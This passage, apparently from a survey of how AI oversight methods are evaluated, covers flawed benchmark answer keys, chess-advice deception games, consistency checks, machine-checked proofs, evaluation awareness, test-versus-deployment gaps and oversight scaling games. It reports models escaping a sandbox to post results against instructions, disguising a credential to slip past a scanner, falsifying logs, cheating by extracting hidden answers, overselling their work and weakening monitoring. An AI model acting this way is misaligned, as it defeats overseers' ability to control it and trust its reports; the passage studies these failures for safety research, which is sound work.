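Most of the tests described so far grade answers against a key that a person wrote or checked. Models are now good enough to expose mistakes in such keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. The physicists who had set those problems then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. After they corrected the errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

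These physicists could still see a mistake once the model's answer had drawn attention to it. But experts who recheck only when the model and the key disagree will miss any mistake the two share, and rechecking fails when they can't tell which of the two is right.

### How a faulty key distorts a result

Automatic tests can also be faulty answer keys. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports, in which hidden tests decide whether a model's fix is correct. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82), or at least 16% of the whole set. In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation",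 which the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct fixes that used any other name. In another, the tests covered three faults but the description mentioned only one.

Flaws like these can also give a model credit for what it remembers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled details from the software's release notes, including the name of a setting that the tests required but the problem description left out.

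OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the benchmark's tests pass incomplete work. The best models had scored 80.3%. A model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks, which can't show whether a model succeeded.

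How much a faulty answer key distorts a comparison of alignment methods depends on which questions it gets wrong. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on ten. If the errors fall at random and no one's answers match them, every score drops by about a tenth and the performance gap recovered (PGR) stays the same. But keys are more likely to be wrong on hard questions. Suppose the unaided supervisor gets 70 easy questions right and 30 hard ones wrong, and all ten errors are among the hard ones. Method A gets 20 hard questions right, including those ten. Method B gets only ten hard questions right, and its answers to the ten questions with a faulty key match the key's wrong answers. Scored with this key, A gets credit for ten hard questions and B for 20, which reverses their true order.

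| | Truly correct | Marked correct | True PGR | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 70 | 70 | 0% | 0% |
| Method A | 90 | 80 | 67% | 50% |
| Method B | 80 | 90 | 33% | 100% |
| Perfect answers | 100 | 90 | 100% | 100% |

The experimenter would choose method B, which is worse. This could easily happen, because a method that trains a model on people's approval may teach it misconceptions shared by the person who wrote the answer key.

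### Chess advice graded by an engine

Chess programs, or engines, have outplayed the best people for decades, so an engine can grade a move that no person could judge reliably. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to study oracles, which are AI systems that can only send and receive messages. A player gets advice from an oracle that plays far better than they do. A random draw decides whether the oracle's goal is for the player to win or to lose, and the player knows the odds but not the outcome. The odds are bad enough that always ignoring the advice would be better than always following it, so the player can benefit from the oracle only by telling good advice from bad.

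The main measurement is the minimum probability that the oracle is friendly at which the player does better by listening to it. A threshold of 40%, below which players should ignore the oracle, would be worse for human supervisors than a threshold of 20%. The player chooses a move before hearing the oracle's advice and may then keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggests, which shows whether the advice changes the player's choice.

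Following advice is not always a sign of good judgment. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, the oracle knows which, and there is a 20% chance that it is friendly. Following the oracle's advice wins 20% of the time and guessing wins 10%, so the player should follow the advice even though the oracle is probably lying. A player in a nearly lost chess position has the same reason to follow advice. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the player's estimated chance of winning, so that researchers can set such cases aside.

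Volunteers tried a version with human advisers in November 2023. *Deception Chess* describes a game in which a fairly weak player faced a computer opponent of middling strength, with advice from three stronger players. One adviser was honest and two wanted the player to lose. The player won, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one particular deceiver was the honest adviser. That deceiver had planned to build trust with mostly good advice and betray the player later, but the computer's position collapsed first.

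The engine's analysis afterwards showed that, at one important moment, the deceiver the player trusted had accidentally saved the player from a possibly losing blunder. All three advisers had privately thought the same queen move was best, and the honest adviser recommended it. The deceiver steered the player away from it by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped, but the engine showed that the queen really could have been trapped. Without an engine stronger than everyone involved, the participants would have drawn the wrong conclusion about who had helped.

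In the only other game the organiser ran, the player was a beginner and the advisers were much stronger. The beginner was short of time and followed a deceiver's advice to capture a rook, although the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible mistake. The beginner lost the queen as a result, and soon lost the game.

*AI debate*, a related exercise, let readers question two advisers about a single chess position, with one person writing both advisers' answers. One reader questioned them at length, even bluffing about ignoring them both, and finished 75% confident in the deceptive one. The engine scored the honest adviser's move at +2 and the move the reader chose at −2, a difference of about four pawns. The reader had examined one of the opponent's possible replies in detail but never asked about the reply that refuted the move. In an earlier puzzle, three readers picked the weaker of two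 moves, but the author conceded that the moves were too close in strength for the puzzle to be a good test.

A few games among volunteers can't show how often deception succeeds, and none of the advisers was far beyond human ability. The games are valuable because an engine can score each move separately. The result of a whole game is a noisy measure, since a poor opponent can rescue a badly advised player. Researchers could also run such tests in large numbers by replacing the people with models. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) does something similar with honest advice. One language model puts an engine's strategy into words, another plays with or without that strategy, and the engine scores the play.

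### Contradictions as evidence of error

Many questions have no equivalent of a chess engine to supply correct answers, but some answers contradict each other badly enough to show that at least one is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests for such contradictions in chess engines and language models.

One consistency check for chess engines uses positions with no pawns and no possibility of castling. The rules then work the same in every direction, so rotating or mirroring the board should leave the position's value unchanged. The engine Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If it rates a position 0.5 and its mirror image 0, at least one rating must be off by 0.25 or more, because the two positions have the same true value, but the check doesn't show which rating is wrong by that much.

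Fluri and colleagues tested 200,000 random positions. Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them, by more than 0.25 in 0.6% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Searching deliberately for bad cases found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. In another check, on a position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

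These failures matter for the adviser games because they show that an engine's evaluation of a single position can be badly wrong. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

The same idea works for forecasts. The probabilities that something will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and the forecast 100-metre world record can't get slower from one year to the next. In 2023, GPT-4 clearly broke the first rule on 10.9% of question pairs, and a rule about conditional probabilities on 58.8% of question sets. Newer models may well do better, but the difference between the two rates suggests that harder checks will still reveal errors when easy ones no longer do.

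Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by how much money someone could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. Someone who sells a $1 ticket on each at those prices collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins. The guaranteed profit is a measure of the inconsistency, and it puts different kinds of contradiction on one scale. (The paper's own calculation uses a more elaborate betting market, in which contradictions close to 0% or 100% cost more.)

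They then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known but occurred after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The most informative check was whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equaled the probability of both. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The check that the probabilities of opposite events add up to 100% had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so it was not a useful guide to accuracy on news questions. The study covered a limited range of models, and part of the relationship may arise because better models are both more consistent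 and more accurate.

Consistency can't establish that answers are correct. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including the one about opposite events. It fails the conditional check, which requires the chance of two events both happening to be half of 50%, or 25%. A forecaster who treats every event as a separate coin flip gives that 25% and passes this check too. These forecasts are perfectly consistent but no better than guessing. A model with a detailed but false picture of the world could be just as consistent and much more persuasive.

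Optimising for consistency makes this worse. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove particular kinds of contradiction, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Fluri and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question. Its failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. There is some contrary evidence. In the April 2026 experiment with AI agents, a method that rewarded a model for keeping the same preference when two replies swapped places recovered most of the performance gap on the chat task. However, that model already had useful knowledge about which replies people prefer, and the researchers needed the correct labels to confirm that the method had worked.

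An experimenter can use consistency checks to reject an alignment method but not to approve one. If a debate judge's verdict changes when the two sides swap places, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct answer. If the verdict stays the same, it may still be wrong.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof checker can certify that a particular answer is right, which consistency checks can't do. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities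 certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take a person more than 23 years.

The program that applies Lean's logical rules is small compared with the proofs it checks, so people can examine the checker instead of the proof. The check works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and whether or not the author was trying to mislead anyone.

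Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The developer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This is the same mistake as in the boat race, where the reward was for crossing arrows.

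Someone must therefore read the statement and every definition it relies on. They must also check the list of assumptions Lean can produce, to make sure that the proof adds none of its own. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short, mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for over a century, and nobody has to read the proof. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to do what its overseers intend.

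Bowkis and colleagues class proving a mathematical result as a "crisp" task, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. They also list compelling but false proofs among the errors that models already make. This suggests using the proof checker Lean to test oversight. The experimenter would choose statements already settled in Lean, half by a checked proof and half by a checked disproof. A strong model would argue in ordinary language that each statement is true, and a weaker judge would decide whether to believe it, perhaps after a debate. The experimenter could then grade the judge on mathematics that neither of them could follow.

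The disproofs are necessary because a failure to produce a Lean proof doesn't show that a statement is false. Even with disproofs, the test grades the judge's verdict on the statement, not on the argument, so a judge who accepts a true statement because of a faulty argument would still get credit. To grade the argument as well, someone would have to translate each step into Lean, and the translation could repair or introduce a gap without anyone noticing.

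People could check the answers to some questions that nobody has answered yet. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because the decisive claims in a proposed solution would be comparatively easy to check. The set has no answer key that could contain errors or leak into training data. But it also provides no ground truth for a problem until someone solves it, so it can confirm an occasional success but can't measure how often a supervisor accepts false solutions.

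### Answers that arrive later

For forecasting questions, the correct answers come from the events themselves. A supervisor can question a model today about next year's events and record how far to trust each prediction. The events will later show whether that trust was justified, so nobody has to be smarter than the model to check. Nobody can leak the answers in advance either, because they don't exist yet. Paleka and colleagues published 900 questions that resolve by 2028, with 3,000 consistency checks that researchers can use in the meantime.

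Waiting for answers is a serious problem when developers replace their models every few months, because the model and perhaps the oversight method will be out of date by the time the answers arrive. Experimenters can avoid the wait by asking about events that have already happened, but only if they know when the model's training data ends and can keep the model from looking up the results.

Outcomes are also noisy. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been the best possible. If every event in a set truly has a 70% chance, a forecaster who always says 70% will have an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says 60% will average 0.22. With independent events, it takes about 340 questions before this difference is twice its standard error. Questions about a single election or war are far from independent, so more would be needed.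 An experimenter may be able to collect that many questions about next month's news, but probably not about rare disasters, where people would most want to know whether to trust a model.

Some forecasts can never be checked because people act on them. If a model predicts that a bridge will collapse and the city closes it for repairs, nobody finds out whether the model was right. Fluri and colleagues point out that a prediction that a suspect will reoffend can't be verified if the suspect is in jail. Forecasts are therefore easiest to grade when the supervisor doesn't act on them, although people would normally act on forecasts from an adviser they trust.

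Recently completed research offers answers sooner. The experimenter asks about a result that the model can't have seen because it is unpublished or appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Chandra and colleagues used unpublished results. Many of their physicists took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed the conditions enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. In one problem, the published paper covered a five-dimensional spacetime, and the question was about a four-dimensional one. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to redo the calculation. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 answered incorrectly because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

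They also asked for numbers instead of formulas, since the same formula can be written in many ways and a language model comparing two versions might make mistakes. This makes grading simple, but the grade covers only the final number. They still found two questions where different conventions gave different valid numbers, and had to accept both.

*PHYRD* (2026) describes a physics benchmark with planned updates that add dated problems from newly published papers. It starts with 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions. The dates let a researcher select only problems that appeared after a given model's cutoff.

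Keeping the answers secret is hard. Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, and one solution was published after the experiments ended. Also, if a model helped write the answer key and the model under test is closely related to it, both may make the same mistake, and the test will record it as a correct answer.

Completed research can be used to test oversight in much the same way as graduate chemistry questions, with newer material. It provides more questions for sandwiching experiments, limited to those that people's own research has already answered. Forecasts and machine-checked proofs can go beyond that research, but only for questions that an event can settle or that can be stated formally.

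## Where do test tasks differ from real deployment?

A sound answer key shows how well a system did on a test, but developers also want to know how it will behave in deployment, when people use it for real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in tests with comparable decisions from real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent comes across something like a warning or a restriction and has to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real use.

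The usual worry is that a model will behave well during a test and badly afterwards, but the opposite can also happen. In either case, developers can't treat a test score as a direct forecast of how the model will behave in deployment.

### Models may notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. How the behavior changes depends on what the model thinks the test is for. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and finds a large folder marked "do not delete". If it suspects a safety test, it may leave the folder alone when it would have deleted it in ordinary use, which makes it look safer than it is. If it thinks the test is about finishing a job despite obstacles, it may delete the folder when it would normally have left it, and the test will overstate how dangerous it is.

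Wrong guesses of this kind may explain Hsu and Arnesen's result. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrongly stated what the test measured. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it an objective moved scores substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether that objective was correct.

A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found the more familiar bias. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) used a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the share of attempts with a shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and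 Arnesen's. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice chose the wording because it had seemed the most revealing in an earlier experiment.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and less common when they added it.

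In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the origin of metagaming, which they define as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. They examined OpenAI's o3 during a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming also increased on hard engineering tasks, and it increased even where the model's reasoning did not get longer. This is probably because thinking about the grader helps a model earn almost any kind of reward.

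A drop in metagaming after later training is hard to interpret. On a task that tempted o3 to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% by release, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On another task, where a high score would block the model's own deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

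A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort measurements of its ability. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way doesn't measure the model's skill at searching.

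Developers now measure whether models are aware of being tested, but they don't always measure how that awareness affects behaviour. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, tools that read the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026), who discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audit results up or down.

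### Measuring how realistic a test looks

Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute measured its progress. The researchers collected records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised the tasks in those records and ran them again in a simulator, where a language model played the user and made up the results of the agent's commands. They then showed other models one real record and one simulated record and asked them to identify the test.

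Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But they could identify the institute's sabotage tests, which give an AI research assistant an opportunity to undermine safety research. The simulator's surroundings were therefore fairly convincing, and the models recognized the tests from the tasks themselves.

Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because the tests involve high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. They point out that if developers later give models such work, the same suspicions should arise in real use, and the tests would still be representative. In the comparison, all the real records came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging, so a difference in writing style could have helped or misled the judges. The method shows only whether a model can recognise a test when asked,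 not whether it considers the possibility unprompted and acts on it.

### Real work lasts longer

A benchmark task often ends within minutes or hours, but some agents now work alone for days. A longer session gives an agent more opportunities to do something its user would not allow. If an agent had a 1% chance of taking an unauthorised action in each hour, a one-hour test would show no such action 99% of the time, while a 100-hour session would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

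OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems of this kind in a model that was built to work for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests missed the problems, which were discovered during limited internal use.

In one incident, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. They would have looked safe in the same test, though perhaps only because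 they were less persistent.

In another incident, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after spotting an access credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and had the program rejoin them when it ran. A safeguard that checked each action separately could have approved every step.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can stop it. According to OpenAI, doing better on the new tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. When it replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but that rating seems to reflect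 what happened more than what the model attempted. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out.

Tests built from real incidents cover failures that nobody had anticipated. Like other benchmarks, they become less informative once developers train against them. The metagaming study warns that if developers count misbehaviour only when a monitor catches it, repeatedly fixing what it catches could favour models that misbehave when they expect no monitoring.

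### Other agents and changing surroundings

Most benchmark tasks give one agent a question that stays the same until the agent answers. In deployment, an agent may share a job with other agents, receive new instructions halfway through, and change the files or websites that it and others will use next.

The NanoGPT incident shows how far such effects can spread. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company, Prime Intellect, was evaluating on the same contest. Opus had found the submission and used its ideas. One model's breach of its instructions therefore changed a different model's test result, an effect that a benchmark can't capture if it resets its environment after every attempt.

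Anthropic found in 2026 that teams of agents were more effective but less aligned than single agents. This may be because an agent responsible for part of a job doesn't see that the whole job breaks a rule, or because agents rely on each other's approval without checking it. Zhang (2026) reports in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* that agents in real coding sessions have falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A test of a single agent can't reproduce this situation because it has no reviewing agent.

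Testers can add some of these features one at a time. The TAB benchmark puts conflicting instructions in the files an agent reads, much as the contest's instructions conflicted with the user's. Automated auditors such as Petri let another model play a user who changes direction mid-conversation. Each addition makes the test more like real work but also adds another possible explanation for a failure.

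### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a failure that seldom happens. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of tasks, and each task is an independent trial. The chance that n trials all go well is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3.0 million trials without a failure. A system that failed at exactly that rate would get through that many trials only 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.05 when n ≈ 3.0 million. In general, 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a small value p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. For the one-in-a-million rate, 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million. If one failure occurs, 95% confidence takes about 4.7 million trials in total.

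Running three million trials is feasible when each is a short question. If each were a ten-hour session, they would take 30 million hours of agent time and cost $120 million, at the $4 an hour that an agent cost in Chen and colleagues' study. A failure rate of one in a million could still matter, because a service that handled 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times daily.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader never misses a failure. Three million small variations on a hundred scenarios provide much less evidence than three million different tasks. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the experimenter needs about six million clean trials. If it also raises a false alarm once in a thousand trials, someone has to review thousands of transcripts. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, more trials do not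 help.

Deliberately searching for failures is more efficient, as Fluri and colleagues' tests of a chess engine showed. But it doesn't show how often users will run into those failures, because the searcher chose cases that were likely to go wrong.

### Rehearsing a release with real conversations

No single method deals with all these differences. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, simulated deployment, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke failures.

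In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. A grader model then counts how many replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. The users wrote their messages for their own purposes, so little in them suggests a test. The new model's rate of evaluation awareness in the simulation was close to its rate in real use and far below its rate in traditional tests.

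The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with what happened after its release. They made similar comparisons for earlier models in hindsight. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In 13 cases, the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the simulation could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

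The correlation overstates how well the method works, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A forecaster could do fairly well by assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories and had no advantage overall. It was more useful in the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of them.

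The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure the developer. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what people asked about mattered less.

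The main experiments left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, and they simulated one reply at a time. They therefore provide little evidence about an agent that works alone for days, although the researchers report promising early results from simulating the tools such agents use. The researchers set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or one case in 33,000, which is about 30 times the rate of a one-in-a-million failure.

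Outside researchers can run a version of the method on public collections of conversations. Its forecasts were weaker but still informative.

### Monitoring real use

Monitoring records what happens with real users, so testers don't have to guess what users will ask. Zhang used a language model to check 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of misbehaviour. The first was overselling, such as when the AI said it had converted all the tests after deleting one it hadn't converted. The second was weakening a monitoring or review process without the user's permission. The sessions came from a public collection and from Transluce, the nonprofit research lab where Zhang works.

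| Severe cases | Public collection | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The difference between the two columns shows that failure rates vary across real-use settings. The users, models and tasks all differed, and Zhang warns that the data can't support a ranking of models. The low figures are also uncertain, since even finding no cases in Transluce's 3,671 sessions would rule out only rates above about 0.08%.

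Metagaming appears to be much rarer in real use than in alignment tests. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled Codex conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures count only written reasoning that the checks flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

Unlike a benchmark, monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened in deployment, which is too late if the harm can't be undone. It also lacks a benchmark's hidden true score, so a judge has to decide from the record whether the agent did what its user wanted. Zhang's judge could compare an agent's claim about its tests with the changes it had made. If the work were too complicated for the judge to follow, the capability gap would return, and a low failure rate might mean only that the judge had missed the failures.

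### Auditors from outside the company

A developer that designs, runs and reports its own tests may overlook problems or have reasons to play them down. Outside assessors can help with both, if they have enough access and freedom to publish.

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, with access to the model's raw written reasoning. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. When METR measured how long a task the model could complete, the result therefore depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary METR published.

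OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a closer arrangement in November with staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

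Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, under terms set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, controls the text of its report, and will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the long-running model whose failures OpenAI's tests missed was an internal model. An unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

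NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of this but welcomes it and considers the four organisations good choices. Both judgments are reasonable, because the assessors can examine evidence that outsiders usually haven't seen, but the public will have to take some of their conclusions on trust.

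Independent assessors can find out whether a test looks artificial, whether its grader makes mistakes, or whether the developer left out bad results. But when nobody can tell whether a model's work is correct, being independent of the developer doesn't help them judge it.

### What simple tasks do better

Simple tests are often better than realistic ones for finding out why something goes wrong, although realistic tests are better for estimating how often it does. In one of the metagaming experiments, researchers told a model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below that threshold would block it. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the version where a high score would block deployment. Since the researchers had changed nothing else, they could attribute the difference to the incentive. Comparing two real conversations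 rarely supports such a conclusion because they differ in so many ways.

Simple tasks are also easy to repeat. Anyone can run the boat race a thousand times with a different algorithm and compare the hidden scores. By contrast, OpenAI could not be sure that its replayed sessions would lead the model to the same misbehaviour, partly because it could not reconstruct the original surroundings exactly. If an agent behaves better in a replay, the new safeguards may have worked, or the replay may not have recreated the temptation.

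A cause found in a small task may matter little elsewhere, just as a method that did well on two small models made no clear difference in Anthropic's production training. Researchers can reduce that risk by studying the same question with both controlled experiments and comparisons with real use. Hsu and Arnesen first found a gap between tests and real use, which showed that the problem existed outside a constructed example. They then changed what they told the agents about the test's objective, which gave them evidence about the cause.

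## Does success on these tasks show that a method will work beyond human ability?

Experimenters can test a method only where they can grade the result. To trust it on a system whose work nobody can grade, a developer has to reason in three steps:

1. The method works across the capability gaps that researchers can test.
2. Nothing the method depends on changes at larger gaps, or when the system passes human ability.
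3. The method will therefore work there too.

The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Debate helped some judges but not others, and weak-to-strong training did well on some tasks and badly on others. Even if a method passed every available test, we would still have to assume that nothing relevant changes when AI systems exceed human ability.

Researchers can test a method across a wide gap in ability if people can still grade both systems. Burns and colleagues' largest model had about ten million times the computing power of their smallest, but people could grade both. Nobody can directly test a wide gap when no one is more capable than the stronger system. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence by measuring how results change as models improve and by working out mathematically when a method would fail.

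### Measuring oversight as both sides improve

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured these trends with four games. In each, an overseer tries to stop an opponent from misbehaving, and language models of different strengths play both roles.

The study rates players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Each model gets one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, chosen to fit its wins and losses. The overseer's chance of winning is then:

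1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. The chance falls to 36% if the opponent is rated 100 points higher, and to about 9% if it is rated 400 points higher. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. On that scale, people would prefer the answer of a model rated 400 points higher about 91% of the time.

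Engels and colleagues then plotted skill at each game against general ability. They expected skill to stay flat until a model can play the game, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once there is nothing left to learn. Skill followed this pattern in a simple counting game, where two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so a model that has worked this out gains nothing from extra ability. For the four oversight games, the researchers used simpler curves where the results did not show all three stages.

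| Game | What the opponent tries to do | Who gains more as models improve | Predicted success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid detection by five villagers, who vote on whom to eliminate | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | Opponent | 10.0% |
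| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Overseer | 9.4% |

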